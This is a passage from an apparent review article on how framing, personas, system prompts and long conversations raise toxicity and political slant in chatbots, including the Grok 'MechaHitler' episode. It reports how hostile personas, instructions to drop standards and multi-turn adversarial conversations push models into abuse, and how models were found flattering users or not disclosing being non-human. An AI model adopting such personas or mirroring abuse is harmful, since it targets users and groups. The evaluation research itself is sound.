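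"Under" is not a hostile word, so hiding it probably worked by disrupting the sentence. A text that starts with a row of underscores looks like a school exercise, and a base model may continue it as one. Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) found a related effect in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, where adding padding to a small Gemma model's instructions changed its internal states and made it worse at labelling online comments. A better measure of a word's importance would therefore be how much more the score falls when that word is hidden than when a typical other word is. The second step of the algorithm already collects the necessary scores.

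Chance can also produce explanations when the original score is close to the threshold. Suppose a prompt's true toxicity rate is 6% and hiding a word makes no difference. The altered prompt will still produce fewer than 5 toxic texts in 100 about 28% of the time. In a 17-word prompt, such as the one about the flag, four or five words would pass the test by luck. The five words listed for OLMo each left only 0 or 1 toxic texts when hidden, so luck is unlikely to explain them all.

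The two models often responded differently to the same prompt. One prompt led to toxic text 27 times in 100 with Llama and 3 times with OLMo, while another did so 19 times with each. Most of the words in the explanations appeared in only one explanation, so the results don't provide a general list of words that lead to toxic text.

The researchers tested whether the words the algorithm picked out for its explanations would also matter in new prompts. OLMo produced toxic text 3.0% of the time when prompts were written around those words, compared with 2.3% for random words from the same original prompts. With about 100 prompts in each group, the 0.7-point gap could easily be chance. Both rates were well above the 0.6% for the whole collection, which suggests that the subject of the original prompts mattered more than the particular words.

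### Headlines and political slant

The same paper applies the method to political slant, which is a different trait from toxicity. For example, a courteous article that gives only one party's case is slanted but not toxic.

Goethals and colleagues had the models write articles from news headlines. A classifier called PoliticalBiasBERT labelled each article as left, center or right. The researchers studied headlines that mostly led to right-leaning articles, a choice they call arbitrary, and found the 20 words that appeared unusually often in explanations. They then tested OLMo on headlines they had not yet used.

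| Headlines (100 in each group) | Right-leaning articles |
|---|---|
| Containing the most flagged words | 49.8% |
| Chosen at random | 38.3% |
| Containing the most flagged words, with synonyms substituted | 31.4% |

The paper reports a standard deviation of about 3 points for each figure, but its significance tests are consistent with those values only if they are standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an average. If they are, the 11.5-point gap between the first two groups has a 95% range of roughly 3 to 20 points, and the 18.4-point gap between the original headlines and those with synonyms has a 95% range of roughly 11 to 26.

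The comparison with random headlines cannot separate the effect of the words from that of the subject, because a headline containing "Netanyahu" is about different events from most others. The synonyms are a better test, because replacing "lawsuit" with "legal case" and "Netanyahu" with "Israeli prime minister" changed the vocabulary but not the news.

However, the headlines with synonyms scored lower than even the random ones, so rewording any headline may make the article less right-leaning. The paper's experiment on story prompts included a control for this. Rewriting the sentences that the algorithm had flagged lowered the average score for negative sentiment from 0.39 to 0.28, while rewriting randomly chosen sentences lowered it to 0.31. Random rewriting therefore produced nearly three quarters of the improvement, although about a third of the randomly chosen sentences had also been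 flagged. The headline experiment had no such control, so some of its 18-point effect may also come from rewording alone.

The classifier may also account for some of the gap. An article written from a headline about Netanyahu will probably repeat his name, and PoliticalBiasBERT may associate it with right-leaning outlets, much as Perspective associates the names of some groups with abuse.

Masking shows that a result depends on a word being present, but only for one model, one prompt and one classifier. It doesn't show whether the word would have the same effect in another sentence, or whether its meaning or its grammatical role was responsible. It also can't explain a model's default behaviour. If a model's replies leaned right whatever the headline, hiding words would change nothing and the algorithm would find no explanations, which would suggest that the cause lay in the model.

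### Neutral and loaded questions

Chatbot developers usually test whole questions. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a set of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has a neutral question, a mildly liberal one, a mildly conservative one and an emotionally charged one from each side. On border policy, the neutral question asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative question describes the situation as an invasion and asks why the country doesn't use its military.

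A grading model, GPT-5 thinking, scored each reply from 0 (no bias) to 1. It checked for five faults: stating political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering only one side, amplifying the user's slant, dismissing the user's viewpoint, and refusing to answer without a good reason.

Replies showed little or no bias when questions were neutral or mildly slanted, and moderate bias when questions were charged. The highest overall scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the newer GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. These scores are hard to interpret in absolute terms because even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score zero. OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies showed signs of political bias. Most real queries have nothing to do with politics,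 so this figure does not measure how ChatGPT handles charged questions.

The test shows that loaded questions get more biased replies, but it doesn't show which feature of the questions is responsible, because the charged question about an invasion differs from the neutral one in its emotion, its premise and what it asks for.

Charged liberal questions had a larger effect than charged conservative ones in every family of models. This could be a property of the models, or the liberal questions could have been more heated. Having people from both parties rate the questions for intensity would help decide between these explanations.

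Amplifying the user's slant was one of the three most common faults, and it is the one closest to toxicity. If a user calls a minister a traitor and the chatbot repeats the insult, the reply is both biased and abusive. But a chatbot can also amplify a political view politely. OpenAI allows its models to mirror a user's tone as long as their reasoning, coverage and facts stay neutral, so a reply that answered swearing with swearing could still score well. The bias scores therefore can't be used as a measure of how often replies are toxic.

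### The same request from opposite sides

For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair sets the same task from opposing political sides, such as an essay in favour of one party's healthcare policy and an essay in favour of the other's. A pair counts as even-handed if the model helps with both requests in similar depth and with similarly strong evidence. A pair would fail if the model wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other.

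| Model | Even-handedness | Tested with a system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

The comparison is not entirely fair to GPT-5, because Claude's system prompt includes instructions to be even-handed. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably change the results, so GPT-5 might have scored higher with similar instructions.

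Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies, including its own. GPT-5, used as a second grader, agreed with it on 92% of individual judgments, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another 85% of the time. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two models disagreed most about Llama 4's replies. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

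Anthropic also measured how often each model acknowledged opposing views and how often it refused to answer. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its replies and Sonnet 4.5 in 35% (Anthropic first published 28% and corrected it eleven days later). Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%.

In Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and refused 2.1% of requests, down from 5.1%. The improvement came mainly from humorous stories that argue a political position and requests to convince the user of something. So Mythos 5's even-handedness had depended on the form of the request as well as its politics.

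In October 2026 Anthropic announced an even-handedness score of 99% for three Claude 5.5 models, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) by The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site. The site ran its own test on two of the models, using 36 pairs of mirrored prompts and a judge model from another company. The judge rated the models even-handed on 34 to 36 of the pairs. This outside check is useful but weak, because even a perfect result on 36 pairs is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 8%.

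A paired test measures only the difference between two replies, so a developer would also have to score each reply for toxicity to find out whether political questions make a chatbot abusive.

### Questions that forbid a balanced answer

An instruction added to a political question can affect the answer as much as the question itself. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarises TechCrunch's account of a test by Convovo, a research and design studio. Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 US midterm races, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok named the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT named the Democrat in 97%.

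A forced choice can make a slight preference look overwhelming, because a model that leans towards one party by one percentage point in every race and always gives its most probable answer will name that party's candidate every time. The local contest made some difference, since Grok chose the Republican in only 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts. OpenAI objects that the test used its developer interface and does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. To measure the effect of the instruction, Convovo would need to ask the same question without it.

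Tests based on ordinary writing tasks find less political slant. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study in which six models wrote just over 148,000 texts on 107 Swedish political issues. The 77 tasks ranged from analyses to opinion pieces and social media posts. The models were usually near the middle of Swedish politics and favoured no single party. GPT's texts were mostly neutral, while Grok's differed clearly from the others on migration, crime and gender. The countries, model versions and tasks all differ from those in the American test, but the contrast for GPT is large enough to show that measured slant can depend heavily on what the tester asks for.

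Instructions can also reduce slant. Harrison (2025) reports on research co-written by the Stanford economist Andrew Hall, in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in popular models' answers on contentious topics. When the researchers prompted the models to be neutral, more users trusted the answers.

### Models that imitate political users

A model's replies can become both more slanted and more toxic when it speaks as a partisan. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues had six models imitate 1,186 real users of X who had discussed the 2024 US presidential election. Each model replied to the same posts as the person it was imitating, so the researchers could compare their replies. They used a larger and a smaller model from each of Google, Mistral and DeepSeek.

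One version of the prompt gave only a number for the user's political leaning, and the other gave the user's name, profile text and 30 past tweets. A reply counted as toxic if it scored above 0.6 on Perspective, and about 5% of the real users' replies exceeded that threshold.

Every model produced few toxic replies when the prompt gave only the user's political leaning. When the prompt included the user's past tweets, toxicity increased, and Google's models produced toxic replies at a higher rate than humans did. The replies also became more partisan. When DeepSeek imitated Republican users, the share of its replies that supported the Republican side rose from about 45% to 95%. When it imitated politically neutral users, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%.

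A faithful imitation of a rude person ought to be rude, so the important question is whether the models went further than the people they copied. Nudo and colleagues compared each reply's toxicity score, t, with the scores of the 30 tweets in the prompt:

P(t) = (number of the 30 tweets that score t or less) / 30

If a model wrote like the user, its replies would be spread evenly over this scale, and about 1 in 31 would score higher than all 30 tweets. For nearly all the models, most replies fell in the upper half. Replies from Google's models peaked sharply at the top, where a reply is at least as toxic as the most toxic tweet in the prompt.

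The measure is relative, so a reply can rank high without being seriously toxic. If all 30 of a user's tweets score below 0.10, a reply that scores 0.12 lands at the top of the scale, though hardly anyone would find it toxic. People may also write more sharply in political arguments than in their other posts. Placing the users' real replies on the same scale would show how much of the overshoot comes from the models. Neither problem affects the finding that Google's models exceeded the human toxicity rate, because that comparison applies a fixed threshold to replies to the same posts.

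The models also exaggerated harmless habits. The rainbow emoji appeared nearly 20 times as often in DeepSeek's tweets as in the real ones, and some campaign hashtags appeared 10 to 15 times as often. This suggests that the models exaggerated whatever was most distinctive about a user, including rudeness. Nudo and colleagues also found that the models caricatured right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones.

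The study links slant with toxicity but doesn't show that one causes the other. Telling the models to take a side did not by itself make them abusive. The past tweets supplied political opinions, insults, slang and a personal style together, and any of these could have raised the toxicity of the replies. Giving the models only a partisan user's polite tweets would help separate the effect of political commitment from that of copied rudeness.

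### Does a reply only mirror the query?

One possibility is that chatbots simply mirror their users. On this view, a particular word matters only because it makes the query ruder or more slanted. The alternative is that some words have an effect of their own, even when the query's tone stays the same. In a simplified form, with t for toxicity, both possibilities fit into one equation:

t(reply) = a + b × t(query) + e(w)

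Here a is the chatbot's baseline, b is the strength of the mirroring and e(w) is the extra effect of a word w. If the chatbot only mirrors the user's tone, e(w) is zero for every word. If b is greater than 1, the chatbot amplifies differences in the user's tone.

There is good support for the idea that models mirror the tone of their prompts. In OpenAI's test, answers to charged questions were more biased than answers to neutral ones. Models simulating Twitter users became more toxic once they had examples of those users' tweets. Even instruction-tuned models write far more toxic text when they continue a toxic sentence opening than a harmless one. But mirroring alone would not explain why Google's models were more toxic than the people they were imitating.

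Group-swap tests provide the best evidence that words matter apart from tone. Gopher's rate of offensive replies varied with the group named in an otherwise identical question. The headline experiment suggests the same for political slant, since "lawsuit" is no ruder than "legal case", but it used one small base model and lacked a control for rewording. Politeness can even accompany worse output. In the Anthropic system card, reviewers found Mythos 5.1 slightly more willing than Mythos 5 to write in an extremist's voice when the request was presented as an academic or historical exercise.

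Mirroring is therefore probably the larger influence when a query is openly abusive, while individual words and the stated purpose matter more when it is civil. To test this directly, researchers could write each question in four versions, polite and rude, each with and without the suspect word. If the word raised toxicity by the same amount in both tones, its effect would be independent of tone. If it raised toxicity only in the rude version, word and tone would interact, and the equation would need a term for that interaction. At toxicity rates of around 1%, the experiment would need thousands of replies to each version.

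## Personas, instructions and earlier turns

A loaded word in a query mainly affects the reply to that query, but a system prompt comes before every query and can set the tone of a whole conversation. An operator can also rewrite the system prompt for all users at once, as xAI did with Grok in 2025. From the second turn on, the chatbot's earlier replies also come before the user's question. Most experiments on text that precedes the query give the chatbot a persona and measure how the toxicity of its replies changes.

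### Ninety personas for ChatGPT

In *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023), Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues reported that giving ChatGPT a persona could make it up to six times as toxic. In March 2023 they tested GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT, with a system prompt that told it to copy a persona's style and vocabulary. Of the 90 personas, 69 were historical figures such as Muhammad Ali and Steve Jobs, 12 were ordinary first names with a country attached, and nine were bare descriptions such as "a good person" or "a nasty person".

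In one task, each persona commented on about 120 subjects, mostly countries, religions, professions and other groups, but also activities such as singing. The researchers collected five replies to each request. In the other task, each persona continued 2,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, once each. The openings came in equal numbers from ten bands of toxicity, so half scored above 0.5 before ChatGPT continued them. The two tasks produced 504,450 replies.

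The table gives average toxicity scores. The comments are replies to requests for something negative, and the middle column shows how often ChatGPT answered instead of declining.

| Persona | Comments, toxicity | Comments, share answered | Continuations, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% | 0.09 |
| A good person | 0.06 | 17% | 0.09 |
| A normal person | 0.14 | 38% | 0.11 |
| Businesspeople | 0.15 | 52% | 0.11 |
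| Sportspeople | 0.24 | 55% | 0.15 |
| Journalists | 0.29 | 70% | 0.15 |
| Dictators | 0.40 | 86% | 0.16 |
| A nasty person | 0.63 | 92% | 0.53 |
| A terrible person | 0.64 | 94% | 0.49 |

The "sixfold" figure is the highest persona score divided by the score without a persona, or 0.64 / 0.11 = 5.8 for comments and 0.53 / 0.09 = 5.9 for continuations. These are ratios of Perspective scores, not of toxicity rates or severity.

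The scores for comments are expected maximum toxicity, which is based on the highest score in each set of five replies and tends to rise with the number of real answers in the set. Without a persona, ChatGPT answered 13% of the time, an average of 0.65 answers in five attempts. As "a terrible person" it produced 4.7, which gave it many more chances of a high score even if its typical answer was no ruder. The continuations avoid this problem because each opening got only one reply. The increase there was just as large, so the sixfold rise was not a side effect of taking maximums.

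However, it applies only to openly unpleasant characters. Dictator personas less than doubled the toxicity score for continuations, and "a good person" left it unchanged. An instruction to be a nasty person is close to a request for abuse, so GPT-3.5's compliance is poor evidence that an innocent persona makes a chatbot abusive. That compliance was still a serious weakness, because anyone building a product on the model could exploit it.

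### Differences between characters and between targets

The toxicity of ChatGPT's replies differed between famous people's personas mostly when it was asked for something negative. It then scored 0.35 as Richard Nixon and 0.14 as Jawaharlal Nehru, compared with 0.13 and 0.12 when it continued sentences. Male personas scored slightly higher than female ones on comments (0.26 against 0.22), but both scored 0.13 on continuations.

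Deshpande and colleagues suggest that the model's view of a person's character explains much of the variation in toxicity. They had an older OpenAI model estimate how likely each persona was to be "bad", and these estimates correlated with the persona's toxicity at 0.7, which would account for about half of the variation. However, if the calculation included the seven openly unpleasant descriptions, they would raise the correlation considerably, because they combine an obviously bad character with very high toxicity scores.

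Toxicity also varied with the group being discussed. Averaged over all personas, comments about races scored 0.22 and comments about sexual orientations 0.33. Among races, scores ranged from 0.10 for Africans to 0.29 for Northern Europeans. Comments about men and non-binary people scored higher than comments about women. The researchers suspect that the people who rated replies during training gave more feedback on some groups than on others. Unequal refusals could produce the same pattern, because if the model often declines to discuss a group, there are fewer replies from which to take the maximum score, which tends to lower it. Perspective tends to overrate the toxicity of text about minorities. This can't explain the gap between Africans and Northern Europeans, which is in the opposite direction, but it could help explain why comments about bisexual people scored higher than comments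 about heterosexual people.

The personas also caused some toxic replies when the request was neutral. More than 8% of the replies to a plain request for a comment scored above 0.5 for toxicity. But the seven unpleasant descriptions make up 7.8% of the personas, so they could account for most of those replies.

### When the request mattered more than the role

Zhang and colleagues tested roles on GPT-4 and concluded that the user's request affected toxicity more than the role did. They used three sets of five roles. They picked the first set at random from GPTeacher, a public collection of role instructions with matching requests. The second set contained the five GPTeacher roles with the most toxic replies, and the third contained five fictional characters known for foul language. Each role received ten ordinary requests and the 20 requests for insults.

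| Role | Ordinary requests | Insult requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.104 | 0.543 |
| Random roles | 0.068 | 0.387 |
| Most toxic GPTeacher roles | 0.192 | 0.503 |
| Foul-mouthed fictional characters | 0.126 | 0.581 |

In every row, the insult requests raised the average score by at least 0.31. Within a column, the scores for different roles differed by no more than 0.20. These numbers support the conclusion, but it also depends on which requests and roles the researchers compared. Asking for an insult instead of a recipe is an extreme change of request, while most of the roles were fairly mild. The scores within each column might have varied more if the roles had included "a terrible person".

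Surprisingly, random roles reduced the toxicity of the insults from 0.543 to 0.387, possibly because a role such as a hard-working chief executive gives the model a polite character to play. However, the baseline is unstable. Without a role, the same 20 requests averaged 0.478 over five runs in another part of the paper and 0.406 in the language test. Measured against those averages, the reduction shrinks from 0.156 to 0.091 or 0.019, so much of it may be chance.

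The most toxic GPTeacher roles also suggest that the request matters. They averaged 0.722 with their original requests but only 0.192 with ordinary ones. Some of this drop was inevitable, because the researchers picked the five highest scores from 3,922 examples, and extreme scores are usually partly due to luck. But a fall of 0.53 is too large for luck alone to explain.

### Why the two studies disagree

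The different starting points probably explain most of the disagreement. Without a persona, GPT-3.5 declined 87% of the requests for negative comments, so a persona could raise toxicity just by getting it to answer. GPT-4 answered all 20 insult requests without a role, so adding a role could not raise toxicity in that way. A sixfold rise was also impossible for GPT-4, because its score started at 0.543 on a scale that ends at 1 and could increase by a factor of 1.8 at most.

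This does not explain the results for ordinary requests, where GPT-4's toxicity started at 0.104 and had plenty of room to rise. The foul-mouthed personas raised it only to 0.126. GPT-4 may have resisted personas better, or the requests may have given the personas nothing to be rude about. GPT-3.5's replies to neutral requests were also fairly mild, averaging 0.17 across the 90 personas, compared with 0.32 when the request explicitly asked for something toxic.

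The studies also used different kinds of roles. The sixfold figure depends on descriptions like "a terrible person", which Zhang and colleagues did not test. Their random roles were more like the businesspeople in the GPT-3.5 study, who scored only 0.15 on comments. The GPT-3.5 requests also often named a group, while the insult requests named no target. GPT-4 without a role refused to insult groups, and the role experiment did not test whether a hostile persona would overcome that refusal.

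The study's 100 combinations of five roles and 20 requests are enough to show that requests for insults produce insults. But five roles are a small sample of the characters a user might assign, so the study cannot rule out that a few characters have a large effect. DecodingTrust, the 2023 project that also produced the prompts of that name, found that GPT-4 became far more toxic when instructed to drop its standards, so the model's system prompt clearly could affect toxicity.

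Together, the results suggest that a persona raises toxicity most when it is openly hostile, the request invites a hostile answer, and the model would otherwise refuse. Confirming this would take an experiment that gave both models the same personas and requests.

### Personality traits

A persona based on a famous person brings a reputation, a vocabulary and a set of opinions, any of which could affect toxicity. The same problem arises when models imitate partisan users. In *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used simpler instructions that described a high or low level of one personality trait. The traits came from HEXACO, a psychological framework with six dimensions: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience.

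The researchers first gave the models a HEXACO questionnaire, and the answers shifted in the intended direction. They then had three models continue 1,199 especially provocative openings from RealToxicityPrompts. These are some of the average Perspective scores:

| Instruction | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.132 | 0.212 | 0.261 |
| High agreeableness | 0.064 | 0.091 | 0.106 |
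| Low agreeableness | 0.330 | 0.318 | 0.367 |
| High honesty-humility | 0.083 | 0.121 | 0.155 |
| Low honesty-humility | 0.119 | 0.115 | 0.181 |

Agreeableness had by far the largest effect. The high and low versions differed by 0.23 to 0.27 in all three models, which is unusually consistent for this kind of research. In HEXACO, disagreeable people hold grudges, criticise others and anger easily, so a model playing one unsurprisingly writes ruder text.

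More surprisingly, almost every personality instruction reduced toxicity. Of the 36 combinations of six traits, two levels and three models, 30 were less toxic than the same model with no instruction. Even low honesty-humility, which stands for traits such as greed and manipulation, reduced toxicity. This resembles the GPT-4 result with random roles. When a model is told to speak as somebody, it may stop treating an abusive half-sentence as text to complete in the same style. If so, a neutral instruction of similar length would be a better baseline for judging a trait than no instruction.

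The low honesty-humility replies also show a weakness of toxicity scores. Their toxicity scores were low largely because the replies were flattering, and 82% of GPT-4o-mini's continuations had a positive tone. Wang and colleagues warn against using low honesty-humility to make a chatbot safer, because users would get insincere praise.

Low agreeableness also increased toxicity with gentler material. On 3,014 openings from BOLD, a collection built to test for social bias, it raised the average toxicity score from 0.031 to 0.153 for Llama but only from 0.026 to 0.045 for GPT-4o-mini. Llama's score rose nearly fivefold but remained low. The models ran with randomness switched off, so the experiment recorded only one reply per opening and could have missed rare toxic replies.

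### The same personas in Chinese

In *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) translated most of the ChatGPT personas into Chinese and tried them on Qwen-Turbo, Ernie 4.5 Turbo, DeepSeek-V3 and Hunyuan-Standard. The researchers asked each model to comment on 240 social groups, using six wordings of the request. They collected three replies to each combination, about 1.48 million in total.

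For the bare descriptions, such as "a nasty person", the researchers compared each score with the same model's score for the same group and the same wording:

r = toxicity with the persona / toxicity without a persona

They then took the median over groups. Hunyuan's ratios mostly stayed between 1 and 1.3 even for "a horrible person". Qwen reached 9.4 with "a hateful person", DeepSeek passed 10 with "a nasty person", and Ernie passed 40 with "a dreadful person".

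Ernie's figure is the least informative of these, because its toxicity without a persona was close to zero. A rise from 0.005 to 0.2 is fortyfold, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.5 is fivefold but leaves the model much more toxic. Liu and colleagues also estimated the average increase in points. The bare descriptions added about 0.08 for Hunyuan, 0.15 for Qwen and 0.21 for Ernie. For DeepSeek, ancient and medieval rulers added nearly 0.40. By this measure DeepSeek was the most sensitive of the four, and the models' ranking depends on whether the increase is measured as a ratio or a difference.

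The study also helps show whether a persona makes answers ruder or only makes refusals rarer, which Deshpande and colleagues' data left open. The bare descriptions made refusals rarer in Qwen and Ernie but more common in DeepSeek, where hostile descriptions still raised toxicity sharply. DeepSeek's answers themselves must have become more toxic, because the toxicity scores exclude refusals and use the highest score among the remaining replies, so extra refusals should have lowered its scores if anything.

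Where the character's sex made a statistically significant difference to refusals, models refused more often when they spoke as women. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because the training text associates women with caution and empathy. Comments about sexual orientation and physical appearance tended to be the most toxic, and the models refused most often when the request concerned sexual orientation, illness, disability, race or religion. The researchers acknowledge that Perspective may miss some of what Chinese readers find offensive, and that they trained their refusal detector only on Qwen's replies.

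### Whether a persona effect carries over

Persona effects that vary this much between models raise the question of whether a measurement on one model is useful for predicting another. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, studied this for opinions, decisions and social judgments instead of toxicity. They used seven pairs of small open models, each consisting of a base model and a version with further training. A persona's effect was the change in the model's preference between two answers, A and B, when one attribute of the persona changed:

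effect = [log P(A) − log P(B)] with one value − [log P(A) − log P(B)] with the other

For 57 attributes, such as tolerance for risk, the researchers measured how further training had strengthened or weakened the effect. They then used the pattern from one model pair to predict another. In 40 of 42 transfers, the transferred pattern predicted worse than assuming that training had scaled every effect equally, and the difference was statistically significant in 29. A more flexible transfer method removed the significant losses but brought no significant benefit. When the prompt was reworded within a single model pair, fitting a new pattern predicted answers better than rescaling the old one in all six pairs tested.

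The results on agreeableness suggest that toxicity may be more consistent than opinions. Still, these findings are a good reason not to apply a multiplier from GPT-3.5 to another chatbot. None of the persona experiments on toxicity used the leading models of late 2026, so the size of the effect in those models is uncertain.

### How earlier replies affect later ones

The model conditions each reply on the whole conversation so far, so an insult in its first reply becomes part of the text it continues in its second. Similarly, the models in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* wrote far more toxic text after a toxic opening, but here the chatbot has written part of the opening itself.

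The researchers who tested Gopher on thousands of group names also had a language model play the user in whole conversations with the chatbot. They sampled 4,000 conversations for each of four methods, with up to eight messages from each side. The simulated user tried to provoke the chatbot in three of the methods and was friendly in the fourth. The share of offensive replies tended to rise over the conversation with all three provoking methods. When every reply so far had been offensive, the next was more likely to be offensive the longer the conversation had lasted.

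The researchers conclude that early offensive replies lead to later ones, and that it is important to stop such conversations quickly. The way replies are generated makes this plausible, but the same pattern could also arise without any such influence. Suppose that, regardless of earlier replies, each reply has a 2% chance of being offensive in 90% of conversations and a 50% chance in the other 10%, where the subject is highly inflammatory. The first reply is offensive 6.8% of the time, but the chance that the next reply is offensive is 37% after one offensive reply and 49% after two. The risk rises only because offensive replies are a sign that the subject is inflammatory.

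The simulated user also read the offensive replies and may have responded in kind, so its messages could have influenced the chatbot's later replies too. An experimenter could separate this influence from that of the chatbot's own earlier words by replacing one offensive reply with a civil one, leaving the user's messages unchanged, and sampling the next reply many times from both versions of the conversation. The difference in toxicity between the two sets would measure the effect of the chatbot's earlier words.

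### Longer conversations with newer models

Recent tests confirm that chatbots give more unsafe replies later in hostile conversations, although the tests cover unsafe replies of all kinds, not just toxic ones. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), nearly all replies were safe at the start, but only about 45% were safe by the eleventh turn. Most of the decline began around the third or fourth turn.

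The same study provides some evidence that the safety of a reply doesn't depend only on the latest message. The simulated user's messages became harmless more often as the conversation went on, but the replies did not become correspondingly safer. Something earlier in the conversation must have continued to influence them. It could have been the chatbot's own unsafe replies, its partial concessions or the user's original harmful requests, all of which remained in the text. The study does not separate these possibilities or describe the accumulated text as the only cause.

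*SafeMT* (2025) found a similar trend in models that accept images as well as text. Harmful replies generally became more common as conversations grew from two turns to eight. For some models, the rate already rose considerably between a single prompt and two turns, so testing only single prompts can make a chatbot look safer than it is.

The way the Chinese study counts refusals can explain why refusal rates fell as the researchers repeated the same request up to ten times, from about 30% to below 20% for Qwen. Each repetition was a new conversation, so no earlier refusal could have influenced the model. But the study normally counts a request as refused only if the model refuses every attempt, so the share of refused requests can fall but not rise as attempts are added.

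These tests mostly use simulated users who want the chatbot to misbehave. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) started from real conversations with ChatGPT. It tested whether 26 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, broke rules against social harms such as flattery, encouraging dependence and failing to tell a user that the chatbot isn't human. The models broke the rules more often in 229 longer conversations than in reply to opening messages, but their ranking was similar in both.

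The increase is hard to interpret because the researchers chose longer conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply had been fine and a later one had broken a rule. Some later messages in these conversations are probably difficult for any model. Longer conversations also give a model more chances to fail at least once. The study is still useful evidence that problems in current models can first appear after the opening turn, but a model that flatters users more as a conversation continues won't necessarily insult them more.

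Most real conversations are also much shorter than those in the adversarial tests. In Yan and colleagues' collection of shared conversations, the median length was two turns and the average was 4.6. OpenAI's classifier flagged 3.2% of the replies, and these came from only 5.8% of the conversations, so a conversation with any flagged replies had about 2.5 of them on average (0.032 × 4.62 / 0.058). Toxic replies clearly cluster, which could mean that one makes the next more likely. But long conversations have more room for them, and toxic replies would also cluster if each reply depended only on the user's requests.

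## What deployed chatbots have shown

Experimenters do not choose what users type to a public chatbot. Some users try to make it misbehave, and the operator can change its instructions overnight. An abusive reply may therefore result from what users typed, what the system had learned or the operator's instructions.

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of an American teenager, on Twitter in March 2016. It withdrew Tay within a day because of racist and antisemitic posts. In many of the worst posts, Tay was repeating text at users' request, so those posts don't show how it answered questions. Tay also produced some offensive replies that nobody had dictated.

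Luda is a clearer case of learned abuse. The South Korean company Scatter Lab built it from private messages between real people and launched it in December 2020 with the persona of a 20-year-old student. When users asked about lesbians, Luda replied with disgust it had learned from those messages. Scatter Lab suspended Luda in January 2021, after about three weeks.

### Grok in July 2025

xAI's chatbot Grok replies in public to people on X who tag it in a post. In July 2025 it expressed support for Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", as *xAI and Grok apologize for ‘horrific behavior’* (2025) reports.

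xAI blamed a prefix that it had added by mistake. According to its statement, which the web page *groks instructies* reproduces, an update to the software around the model began adding a set of outdated instructions to Grok's input late on July 7. The language model itself was not involved. xAI noticed the bad replies the next morning and disabled Grok on X that afternoon, about 16 hours after the update.

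The update was one of several changes and events that month (times are Pacific):

| Date in July 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 | Elon Musk announces that xAI has "improved @Grok significantly" |
| 6 | xAI's published system prompt now permits "politically incorrect" claims |
| 7, about 11 p.m. | The update adds the outdated instructions |
| 8, 3:13 p.m. | xAI disables Grok on X |
| 9 | xAI launches a new model, Grok 4 |
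| 12 | xAI publishes its explanation |
| 15 | xAI announces further changes to Grok 4's prompt |

Most of the eleven added instructions look harmless, such as the one to reply in the same language as the post. To find the harmful ones, xAI removed parts of the text and checked how the output changed, a method called ablation. It blamed three lines: a statement that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct"; an instruction to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in the reply; and an instruction to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

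According to xAI, these lines made Grok favour engaging replies over its usual values and reinforce any leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech. The instruction about tone is the most relevant to framing because it directed Grok to mirror the text it received, which models already tend to do.

xAI deleted the added instructions and tested the repaired system on simulations of the threads that had gone wrong. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reports that the updated prompt told Grok to trust its own knowledge and values and to assume that posts on X were biased.

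xAI removed the permission to be politically incorrect from Grok 3's prompt after the antisemitic posts, but The Decoder found it in the prompt for Grok 4. An unofficial copy of that prompt, *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), still contains the permission but requires empirical evidence for such claims. BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* reports that xAI then appeared to remove it from Grok 4 as well.

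Grok's old replies also affected the new model, Grok 4. When users asked it for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme, according to an xAI statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2025). xAI added a line to the prompt telling Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of earlier versions.

### An unplanned before-and-after test

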